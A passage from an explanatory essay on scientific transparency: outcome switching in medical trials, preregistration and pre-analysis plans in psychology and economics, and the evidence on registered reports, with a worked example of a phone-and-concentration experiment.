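| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters. Its editors replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that they lacked space for every outcome, and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry. The argument about space is weak because many papers contained outcomes that nobody had planned, and the comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters, after an average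 delay of 150 days, but its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been misreported.

The editors of *Annals* gave the fullest objection, writing that specifying outcomes in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship", since a trial's original plan can be wrong. It can, but CONSORT already allows changes as long as authors disclose them. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, yet none of their five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. Across all five journals, the letters led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

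The 87% figure includes discrepancies in secondary outcomes, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any of the discrepancies mattered to patients, so it does not mean that 87% of the trials reached the wrong conclusion. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is more serious. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant results in half of the trials.

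### Recent figures

Later studies give little sign that the problem has gone away. The 2023 review pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, with no clear trend by year of publication. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a 2024 analysis of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, found discrepancies in 27%, most often a change in when the outcome was measured. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, from May 2026, found them in 18%.

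These rates depend partly on which version of the registry entry someone compares with the paper. Researchers can edit their entries, though ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, a 2025 study of 122 trials, lists 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last versions of the entries, but only nine between the last version and the paper. The transfusion study used the final version, so it may have missed most of the switching.

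In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) compared the first and latest versions of the registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), researchers had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or redefining it, and 51 had at least one change of any size. In all but one of those 51, researchers registered most of the changes after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome or had published the paper, and in about 90% they disclosed the changes in neither the registry nor the paper. Some of these changes are probably harmless. The most common type made an outcome more specific, and researchers may tidy an entry when they post their results. But a reader who sees only the latest version cannot tell whether researchers clarified an outcome or switched it.

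Many researchers also register too late. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them after enrolling the first participant, with a median delay of 193 days, and had not registered 23 at all. Eventually, 155 (88%) appeared in journals, all but one outside *The BMJ*. Ninety-six were in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 of the papers acknowledged the problem.

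From 2021 the *BMJ*'s submission form asked authors whether they had registered their trial in advance. Of 72 who answered and had registered late, 60 said they had registered in advance. Some may have misunderstood the question or relied on US law, which allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols. The US rule would account for few of the late registrations in the earlier group, as only about one in ten came within 19 days. The sample consists of trials that editors had flagged, so it does not show how common late registration is overall. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* gives a better indication for COVID-19 research. Of 188 COVID-19 trials used in evidence reviews, 109 were registered in advance, 39 late and 12 never, with the rest unclear.

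A few researchers have made a late registration look timely by changing the trial's recorded start date. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (2024) found 235 such cases among 11,908 trials, or about 2%. In two-thirds of them, the date changed after the trial was complete. Even the recorded start date of a trial may therefore be unreliable.

### Who makes the comparison

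In April 2025 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors stopped listing journals that claimed to follow its recommendations, because many did not and it could not verify the claims (ICMJE, 2025). In January 2026 it added that authors who use a registry without WHO approval should also register in an approved one (ICMJE, 2026). The *BMJ* now publishes each trial's protocol alongside the paper, and since 2024 it has required authors to deposit anonymised patient data openly before publication, according to *Availability of individual patient data*. The 2025 edition of CONSORT revises the items on access to the protocol and analysis plan and on changes made after a trial starts, according to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

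These measures help a determined reader, but most readers will not spend hours on the comparison, and peer reviewers often don't make it either. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial and found that only 34% had looked at a registry.

Showing reviewers the registry entry may not be enough to make published outcomes match registered ones. Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this with 419 manuscripts at 13 journals in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. Some reviewers received a sheet showing when the authors had registered the trial and what primary outcome they had declared. Among the papers the journals published, 40% of those whose reviewers had the sheet reported a primary outcome consistent with one registered in advance, compared with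 38% of the others. This is limited evidence against the sheet, because reviewers could correct a switched outcome but not a late registration, and a paper on a late-registered trial counted as a failure regardless. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Medicine already has much of what an effective system needs. Researchers have a legal duty to register trials, which psychology and economics mostly lack, and the public record usually names one main outcome. Without that record, Goldacre and colleagues would have had much less to check. But the law covers registry entries, not journal articles, and editors, who could refuse a paper, have often left others to compare it with the registry. Goldacre and colleagues argue that journals could do this with less work than outsiders, since an editor who notices a mismatch can ask the authors to explain it. Blanco and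 colleagues also think editors should verify registration themselves, and that journals should print the dates of registration and first enrolment in every trial's abstract.

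## Preregistration in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists have no legal duty to register their studies, as medical researchers do, so they mostly preregister by choice or because a journal expects it. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, searched 19 leading economics journals and found that the number of papers with a preregistered experiment rose from seven in 2017 to 190 in 2023. They also surveyed 519 experimental economists, of whom 86% had preregistered at least one study, mainly to signal credibility or to satisfy a journal. Other fields are further behind. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, cites a range of 7% to 16% for the share of psychology articles that were preregistered in 2022, and an informal estimate of under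 1% for ecology and evolution in 2023.

### What researchers write down, and where

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, give a useful minimum for a preregistration. They compared a plan with the finished paper only if the plan contained a research question or hypothesis, the variables, how the researchers would measure or manipulate each one, a sample size, a procedure and a statistical model. A careful plan also states which participants the researchers will exclude and when they will stop collecting data.

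According to the textbook chapter *Principles of good data analysis*, researchers can also preregister a study of existing data, as long as they have not begun the analysis. Outsiders then have to trust them, because it is hard to verify that nobody has looked at the data.

Most plans in these two fields go to one of three websites. The Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the Center for Open Science, accepts anything from a structured form to an uploaded document. AsPredicted asks a few short questions and gives an example answer for each. Nobody can alter an entry there later, and the site shows which co-authors approved it. Simonsohn (2024), one of AsPredicted's designers, explains in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique* that its software flags entries that closely resemble one another and links similar ones registered within days of each other. These checks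 make it harder to register several versions of a plan and cite only the convenient one.

The American Economic Association (AEA) opened the third site in 2013, for randomised trials. Its compulsory fields cover only a basic outline of the study. In the last field, researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan, a detailed statement of the exact statistical analyses they will run, and about half do. Nobody vets these plans. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) point out that psychologists usually take "preregistered" to mean that such a plan exists, whereas an economist can truthfully call a study preregistered without one.

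### One hypothesis, registered two ways

Suppose a team suspects that students concentrate better when their phones are out of the room. The team could register the same experiment in either of these ways.

| | Vague entry | Binding entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Phones affect concentration | Students who leave their phones outside will overlook fewer spelling mistakes than students who keep them in their bags |
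| Sample | About 200 students | 200 students, 100 assigned to each group at random; recruitment stops when the 200th finishes |
| Measure | Performance on attention tasks | How many of 60 planted mistakes a student fails to mark in ten minutes of proofreading |
| Exclusions | Inattentive participants | Anyone who leaves before the ten minutes are up, and nobody else |
| Analysis | Compare the groups, controlling for relevant factors | Two-sided Welch's t-test on the group averages, 5% threshold, no adjustments |
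| What would count against the hypothesis | Not stated | A p-value above 0.05, or more overlooked mistakes in the group without phones |

If the team used three attention tasks, had two reasonable definitions of "inattentive" and could either adjust for age or leave it out, twelve analyses (3 × 2 × 2) would fit the vague entry. If phones make no difference, twelve independent tests would give at least one false positive 46% of the time. Overlapping tests like these would do so less often, but still well above 5% of the time. The vague hypothesis also lets the team claim success if phones improve attention. Only one analysis fits the binding entry, and a reader can quickly check whether the team ran it.

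Real preregistrations are often vague. Brodeur and colleagues found economists who had registered outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices". Claesen and colleagues collected 38 plans from a leading psychology journal and had to set aside 11 before checking anything. They could not tell which document was the final plan in four cases, and the other seven plans lacked some of the minimum content, usually the statistical analysis.

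### Whether registered studies report fewer successes

If preregistration reduces p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found both when they compared preregistered psychology articles with 900 others, ten from each of 90 journals. They took the result from each article that bore most directly on its main question. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) gives the share of positive results as 64% for the preregistered articles and 79% for the others. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.16 for the preregistered articles and 0.36 for the others.

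Van den Akker and colleagues later made a closer comparison and found no such differences. They took 193 preregistered studies whose authors had earned a journal's preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize from the Center for Open Science, and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. Pick and colleagues report that the preregistered studies had positive results 69% of the time and the unregistered ones 68%. The average effect was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.18).

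The preregistered studies looked better planned. In 55% of them, compared with 23% of the others, researchers had based the sample size on a power analysis, which calculates how many participants are needed to detect an effect of a given size. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others.

This comparison does not rule out a moderate benefit. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues report a 99% confidence interval of −0.56 to 0.59 for the difference in positive results, on a logarithmic scale. If 68% of results in unregistered studies are positive, the rate for preregistered studies could be between about 55% and 79%. A fall as large as the one Schäfer and Schwarz reported is just outside that interval.

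The two teams may disagree because Schäfer and Schwarz included registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, and van den Akker and colleagues left them out. Early acceptance reduces publication bias, so registered reports should contain fewer positive results than studies with only a registered plan. This is a plausible explanation for the gap in positive results, but it works less well for effect sizes, because Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effects in registered reports (0.18) and ordinary preregistered studies (0.22).

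The choice of comparison group may matter more for effect sizes. Preregistration is more common in some branches of psychology than in others, and those branches may study smaller effects. Pairing studies by topic removes much of this difference, but sampling from all of psychology does not.

The way van den Akker and colleagues counted results could also have hidden a real difference. They averaged each study's main result with its lesser ones, although researchers have most reason to p-hack the main one. They also counted only registered hypotheses in the preregistered studies, but nearly every test in the results sections of the others. If minor tests fail more often than major ones, this lowered the success rate of the unregistered studies. Larger samples in the preregistered studies could also have hidden a difference, since they detect more real effects and so might make up for the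 false positives that preregistration prevented. But van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample size.

Wiseman and Watt suggest another explanation, that registration works only when somebody examines the plan. They studied a registry that Watt helped found at the University of Edinburgh in 2012 for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to almost all, and then post the plans permanently. Of 100 hypotheses in these registered studies, 16 were supported, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals.

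Parapsychology is a useful field for studying false positives because most scientists doubt that the effects it tests for exist. But Wiseman and Watt counted results that researchers had only posted to the registry as well as those they had published, while every study in the comparison group had been published in a journal. Publication bias could therefore explain some of the gap, even if reviewing the plans had no effect on how researchers analysed their data. The teams that used the registry may also have been more careful or more sceptical to begin with.

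### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, registration can be studied separately from planning because many economists register without a pre-analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan attached.

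Brodeur and colleagues used a caliper test to look for p-hacking. They converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the 5% threshold when the absolute value of z is at least 1.96. If nobody selects results, there is no reason for them to cluster just above 1.96, so an excess there suggests that researchers have adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that journals have favoured significant results.

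Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration alone made no detectable difference. Among results close to the significance threshold, those from preregistered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, a gap easily within the range of chance (p = 0.45). But among preregistered trials, the share of these results that were significant was about 10 points lower when the researchers had attached a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones.

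| Trials | Articles | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

This result supports detailed plans, but only tentatively. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered this part of their analysis and call it exploratory. The 10-point difference disappeared at the 10% significance threshold. In the caliper test, trials with a plan did not differ reliably from unregistered trials. They looked better only when compared with trials registered without a plan. Plans may reduce p-hacking, or the economists who register without one, perhaps just to meet a journal's rule, may be unusually prone to it.

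Registration might also be more effective than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered at any time before it ended, and only 29 articles met the stricter test of registration before the trial began. Randomised trials in economics also show relatively little p-hacking, which leaves less for registration to prevent. A caliper test cannot detect p-hacking that pushes a result far past the significance threshold.

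The registrations placed only loose limits on what the articles reported. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles were for outcomes missing from the registration. Vague registrations covered more of the published estimates (74%) than specific ones did (68%), because a term as broad as "health outcome" can include many different measures.

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of those with statistical results reported only null findings in their abstracts. Preregistered studies were somewhat more likely to report null or mixed findings, but the difference was small compared with the overall preference for significant results.

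### How much detail is enough

Röseler (2025) argues in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* that a preregistration written in prose still allows p-hacking, even when the analysis is a simple correlation. He proposes registering the analysis code.

The phone experiment shows how a carefully worded plan can still leave a gap. Suppose the scanner loses the second page of several students' answers. The binding entry forbids the team to drop those students, but the team could either count every mistake on the lost page as overlooked or estimate a total from the first page. Both methods are consistent with the entry, and they may give different p-values. A script that the team had written beforehand and tried on made-up data would have had to handle missing pages in one particular way. That way might not be sensible, though, and correcting the script afterwards would change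 the plan.

Other researchers think that plans are already too long. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues assessed 300 preregistrations in *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) and concluded that they often lacked methodological detail, though more comprehensive templates tended to produce more complete plans. The team's own preregistration ran to 6,247 words. Simonsohn objects that the team judged each plan in isolation and marked it down for omitting things that any reader would assume, such as the use of a 5% significance threshold. He wants plans to contain only what helps a reader detect p-hacking or HARKing, because people rarely read long ones.

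As a test, Simonsohn looked up the AsPredicted entry that received the lowest score, 8 out of 100. Its hypothesis was that people would remember the positions of objects better after circling the word "we" than after circling "I". The entry also listed the outcome measure, the two conditions, the type of analysis and a target of 130 participants. Simonsohn summarised it in 49 words and argued that this much detail would have prevented every form of p-hacking in the simulations he published with Simmons and Nelson. He conceded that the entry left open whether any participants would be excluded and described the analysis too loosely.

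Simonsohn also found a flaw in the comparison of templates. About 85% of the OSF plans came from the prize competition, whose organisers had checked that each plan was detailed enough and let authors revise it if it was not. The AsPredicted plans had no such check, so the OSF plans would probably have scored higher whichever template their authors had used. Simonsohn has an interest in AsPredicted's reputation, but this criticism does not depend on that interest.

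Simonsohn and Röseler are concerned with choices of different sizes. The simulations left four large choices open, and a few specific sentences are enough to close them. Code can close the remaining choices, which will often matter less but can still determine whether a result with a p-value near 0.05 is significant. Code may be most useful for specifying the analysis. In his dissertation, *Preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker found that plans gave especially little information about the statistical model and how the researchers would draw conclusions from it.

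### How often researchers depart from their plans

A binding plan is of little use if researchers ignore it and readers don't notice. Claesen and colleagues examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge from February 2015 to November 2017. Of the 27 studies with usable plans, two followed the plan in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked, and one deviated from it but disclosed every deviation. In the other 24, the researchers left at least one deviation undisclosed or only partly disclosed, and in nine of these they fully disclosed none. Most of the problems involved three parts of the plan.

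| Part of the plan | Followed | All deviations disclosed | Undisclosed deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many of these deviations were small. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and said so. Others had removed repeated entries from the same internet address without mentioning it, because they thought everyone did that. Some had added analyses at a reviewer's request. Claesen and colleagues did not assess whether any deviation changed a conclusion, and they stress that their figures are not evidence of deliberate p-hacking. They also gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to tell whether they had followed it, which favors the vaguest plans.

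These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, so the researchers had little experience with the practice. But van den Akker and colleagues again found frequent undisclosed deviations in the later sample of 300 from 40 journals, and no sign of improvement over time. Researchers followed their plans most closely in measuring variables and least closely in data collection, statistical models and exclusions.

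Researchers also change their hypotheses after registering them. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. They found that 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. If researchers were making these changes to obtain better results, the new and altered hypotheses should have been significant more often than the rest, but the team did not find sufficient evidence that they were. It had too few cases to run the same check on the omitted hypotheses, which are the ones a researcher would be most tempted to hide.

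Readers can take deviations from a preregistered plan into account only if they know about them. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, most economists thought researchers should be free to depart from a plan as much as they liked, as long as they documented and explained the changes. About 70% said they looked at the preregistration at least some of the time when reviewing a paper, but they disagreed about who was responsible for checking it. Even reviewers who check may struggle to tell whether a paper followed its plan. Claesen and colleagues found authors who had registered a measure of "racial prejudice" and reported one of "racial bias", leaving readers to work out whether these were the same.

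### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Researchers should sometimes depart from a preregistered plan. Claesen and colleagues write that following a defective plan exactly would be bad statistical judgement. But researchers usually discover the defect when they look at the data, and by then they may also know which correction would favour their hypothesis.

Suppose the phone experiment goes as planned, except that five students in the group without phones hand in blank sheets, missing all 60 mistakes. The other 95 miss 8 on average. The 100 students who kept their phones miss 10 on average, and in both groups most scores are within about 4 of the average. The registered t-test compares averages, and its p-value relies on those averages varying from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve, which is doubtful with five such extreme scores. The blank sheets also raise the average of the group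 without phones to 10.6, so the hypothesis now appears slightly wrong.

| Analysis | Which group did better | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Registered t-test | Students with phones | 0.64 |
| Test based on ranks | Students without phones | 0.01 |
| T-test without the five blank sheets | Students without phones | Below 0.001 |

A rank-based test replaces each score with its position in the overall order, so a blank sheet counts only as the lowest score, no matter how far below the others it falls. It suits these data better than the registered test. But it addresses a slightly different question, whether a student from one group tends to score higher than a student from the other, and it also gives the result the team wanted.

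Dropping the blank sheets is harder to defend. The team had registered that it would exclude only students who left early. The five students may have misunderstood the instructions, but they may also have been annoyed at losing their phones and refused to do the task. If they refused, their blank sheets are an effect of the treatment, and removing them would hide the harm it did.

The team should report the registered test first and state that the hypothesis failed it. It can then present the rank-based test as a deviation, giving the reason for it and the results of both tests, so that readers can see how much depends on the change. One study in Claesen and colleagues' sample is a good model. It excluded four people who had clearly not followed the instructions, although no registered rule covered them, and reported that including them changed none of the results. The phone team could not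 report that its change made no difference, so it would need a new experiment before it could claim much.

The team would have been in a stronger position if, before anyone compared the groups, a colleague had removed the group labels and shown the team all 200 scores together. The team would have seen the five extreme scores and could have chosen the rank-based test without knowing which group it would favour. If phones make no difference to anyone's score, random assignment ensures that the labels are unrelated to the scores, so a choice based on the scores alone cannot favour either group. The team could then have shuffled the labels thousands of times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. This keeps the false-positive rate at 5% even though the team chose its test after seeing the scores. It also answers Rubin's objection that nobody can compute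 an error rate once a plan is open to change, but only for changes that researchers make without seeing the labels.

Alternatively, the team could have registered a rule such as "if more than four students score above 40, use the rank-based test". Such rules help with problems researchers can foresee, which is one reason to run a small pilot study before writing the plan.

### Claims of preregistration that did not hold up

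The word "preregistered" may reassure readers who never open the plan. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* paper about pledges. The paper's abstract describes the study as preregistered. A plan did exist, so the post concedes that this "isn't a lie", but the evidence in the paper did not come from the planned analyses, and the authors did not tell readers so. The post still treats the case as a success for preregistration, because outsiders could compare the paper with the plan and see the problem.

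A more embarrassing case involved some of the best-known advocates of preregistration. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had contributed a total of 16 new experimental findings, then repeated their own and one another's experiments. The replications produced a significant result in the expected direction 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects. Protzko and colleagues credited the higher rate to large samples, confirmatory tests, open methods and preregistration. Their team included Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who wrote *False-Positive Psychology* with two colleagues.

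They also stated that they had preregistered their analyses. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer went through the project's public files and disputed this. The laboratories had registered plans for the individual experiments, but not for the analysis behind the claim in the title. The files indicated that the project had begun as a study of whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment.

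The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited both the incorrect statements about preregistration and concerns that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Protzko and colleagues agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements but rejected the other concerns.

Because of the retraction, the paper is no longer evidence that preregistration makes findings replicate, and it was weak evidence even before. All four laboratories had used all of the recommended practices, so the study had no comparison group without them and could not show whether preregistration had contributed more than large samples or a choice of effects that were easy to reproduce. The retraction does not mean that the 16 findings are false, because the laboratories did register and repeat those experiments.

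## Registered reports: review before the results exist

When researchers preregister a study, usually nobody outside the team judges the plan before the data arrive, and a journal can still reject the finished paper because its results are dull. Registered reports change both. Three journals introduced the format in 2012 and 2013, and more than 300 have since offered it, most of them in psychology.

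### The two stages

At stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, their methods and their planned analyses, along with any pilot data. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask reviewers to judge whether the question is important, whether the hypotheses are plausible and well reasoned, and whether the methods and analyses are sound and feasible. If the plan passes, usually after revision, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the approved plan. The authors collect the study's data only after this acceptance.

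At stage 2, the authors add their results and discussion. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, explain that reviewers check whether the authors carried out the plan competently and reported any deviations openly. Reviewers also check that the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they cannot ask for a different design or reject the paper for a null result.

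The promise can also depend on quality checks that both sides agreed on at stage 1. The *Journal of Consumer Research*, which issued guidance for registered reports in 2026, asks authors to define the conditions for a valid test, such as participants understanding the survey. A good check does not depend on whether the results favour the hypothesis, so nobody can use it to discard an unwelcome result.

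Suppose the team with the phone experiment had submitted its plan to a journal. A reviewer might object that spotting spelling mistakes depends on reading skill as well as concentration, and suggest testing everyone once beforehand. She might ask what the team would do with blank sheets, and deciding that in advance would have spared it an awkward decision later. She might also want a check that students in the no-phone group had left their phones outside.

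The reviewer could also work out how small a difference the sample could reliably detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 mistakes in each group, 200 students give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.6 mistakes. The team would need about 500 students for the same chance of detecting a difference of one mistake. The sample size also determines which differences a null result can rule out. If the two groups of 100 had equal averages, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.1 fewer mistakes to 1.1 more, so a real difference of one mistake would still be plausible. With 500 students, the interval would run from 0.7 fewer to 0.7 more.

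Preregistration only records a criterion, but stage 1 review also lets outsiders say that it is a bad one. This partly answers Szollosi and colleagues, who objected that registering a poor measure does not improve it. Reviewers may also stop what Maziarz calls pre-hacking, but only if they notice and object to a comparison that looks chosen to favour one result.

In-principle acceptance also removes researchers' strongest reason to p-hack, because they no longer need a positive result to publish. Other reasons remain. In a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) found that papers with more supported hypotheses attracted more citations, even among registered reports. Researchers may also want their theory to be right.

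Reviewing a plan without results does not seem to make reviewers lenient. *Editorial symposium pre results review* describes a journal symposium in which economists reviewed submissions this way. The symposium received 21 submissions, and 37 of the 45 reviews recommended rejection. The editors invited resubmissions in three cases and thought the reviewers' recommendations were much like those for ordinary papers.

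### How often the hypotheses succeed

If publication bias and p-hacking inflate the number of positive results, registered reports should have fewer positive results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. O'Mahony later matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as she could find. She counted every hypothesis, and could identify at least one in 381 of the 510 papers.

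| Measure | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis supported (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| The same, without direct replications | 50% | 96% |
| Average share of a paper's hypotheses at least partly supported (O'Mahony) | 46% | 78% |
| Average share fully supported | 35% | 62% |
| Average share not supported | 51% | 17% |

These gaps are much larger than those between preregistered and unregistered studies in the closest comparison, by van den Akker and colleagues. But researchers choose whether to write a registered report, and that choice could produce a gap even if the format did not change anyone's behavior. Researchers may use registered reports for their riskier hypotheses, since a null result will not prevent publication. Or the researchers who use the format may be unusually careful people who would have reported their null results anyway.

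A rough calculation indicates how much riskier hypotheses could explain. If researchers report everything, the share of positive results should be

π × power + (1 − π) × α

where π is again the share of hypotheses that are true and α the false-positive rate. With a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a field in which half of the hypotheses are true would get positive results 42.5% of the time, close to the rate in registered reports. If 90% were true, the rate would be 72.5%. Even if every hypothesis were true, it would be only 80%. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses and almost never miss a real effect.

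Riskier hypotheses could therefore explain much of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. Something else must push the ordinary papers up to 96%, and selective reporting is the obvious candidate. If registered reports attract more careful authors, who report null results that others hide, the ordinary literature is still biased, but the format deserves less credit for the honest reporting in registered reports.

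The comparison has other weaknesses. Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. Looking only at the first hypothesis may also inflate the rate of positive results in ordinary papers, whose authors can see the results before choosing which hypothesis to put first.

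O'Mahony's study deals with both problems and still finds a gap. She describes her results as very similar to the earlier ones, but she bases this on medians. In the median ordinary paper all the hypotheses had at least some support, and in the median registered report half did. The averages in the table differ by 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. Her average of 78% for ordinary papers is also less suspicious than the earlier 96%, particularly as it includes partial support. But if power were 80%, nearly every hypothesis would still have to be true to reach it. Her matching cannot rule out that registered reports test riskier hypotheses or have more careful authors, because two papers in the same journal on the same topic can differ in both respects.

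O'Mahony also found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers, although reviewers are supposed to make authors state their predictions clearly. On average, 69% of a registered report's hypotheses were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in an ordinary paper. One possible reason is that HARKing makes ordinary papers look clearer, because it is easier to write a precise prediction once you know the result. In a separate check of 12 papers of each type, she found signs of HARKing only in the ordinary ones, but 24 papers are too few to settle the question.

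### Whether the research is better

A lower success rate may mean less bias, but it could also mean that registered reports are bad at detecting real effects. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to judge the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers for the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched paper, in random order. They rated the question and methods before seeing the results, then the analysis and findings after reading them, and finally the paper as a whole.

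Registered reports had the higher average rating on all 19 criteria. They were rated substantially higher for the rigour of their methods, the rigour of their analysis and their overall quality. They were rated slightly higher for the novelty of their question, though the data were also compatible with a small advantage for ordinary papers. This is some evidence against the worry that registered reports will fill journals with sound but boring studies.

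About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to more careful researchers. But a researcher can still choose a registered report for her best-planned study and use ordinary journals for the rest. Riskier hypotheses are a less likely explanation here than in the studies of positive results, because the reviewers rated the methods before they knew whether the hypothesis was supported.

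The blinding was weak, since O'Mahony points out that most reviewers correctly guessed which papers were registered reports. A good opinion of the format could therefore have raised their ratings. Soderberg and colleagues also found higher ratings for registered reports among reviewers who said they were neutral or sceptical about the format, which makes this possible bias less worrying. But ratings of rigour are only indirect evidence that a finding is true, and replicating the findings of both kinds of paper would be a more direct test.

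Research since then has not separated the effects of the format from those of the people and projects it attracts. Syed and Frankenhuis, who favour registered reports, wrote in September 2025 that the few existing studies had not ruled out differences in how risky the hypotheses were or in how motivated and diligent the researchers were. A randomised trial could do so, because chance would decide which projects used the format. Researchers at the Center for Open Science set out a plan for one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022).

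### What the format costs

The main drawback is delay. Stage 1 review typically adds several months before the research can begin, which is a serious problem for someone on a short contract. Clinical researchers may also need approval from an ethics committee, and may need it again if they change the plan to satisfy the journal. Reviewers can work much faster if they have agreed to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists willing to review a plan within 24 to 48 hours of accepting the task.

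Peer Community In Registered Reports, a non-profit platform launched in 2021, also saves time by having its reviewers assess both stages of a study as a preprint, independently of any journal. O'Mahony explains that if the reviewers recommend the paper, its authors can choose among partner journals that will publish it without further review. Authors still wait for the first review, but they don't have to start again at a second journal if the first one turns them down.

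Journals continue to adopt the format. *Development and Psychopathology* had begun to accept registered reports by September 2025. The *Journal of Consumer Research* also accepts them, but its editors expect them to make up only a very small proportion of its papers. The editors worry about promising to publish a study that turns out to be uninformative, so authors must show that readers will learn something from every likely result. This requirement suits a test between two theories or a precise estimate of an important effect, but not a speculative search for an effect whose absence would surprise nobody.

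For the same reason, the format suits most exploratory research poorly. Authors can add unplanned analyses at stage 2 if they label them as exploratory, but journals differ in how many they allow. Syed and Frankenhuis say authors may run as many as they wish, whereas the *Journal of Consumer Research* permits only a minimal amount, reported briefly. Such a limit is a real drawback if the most interesting finding was unexpected.

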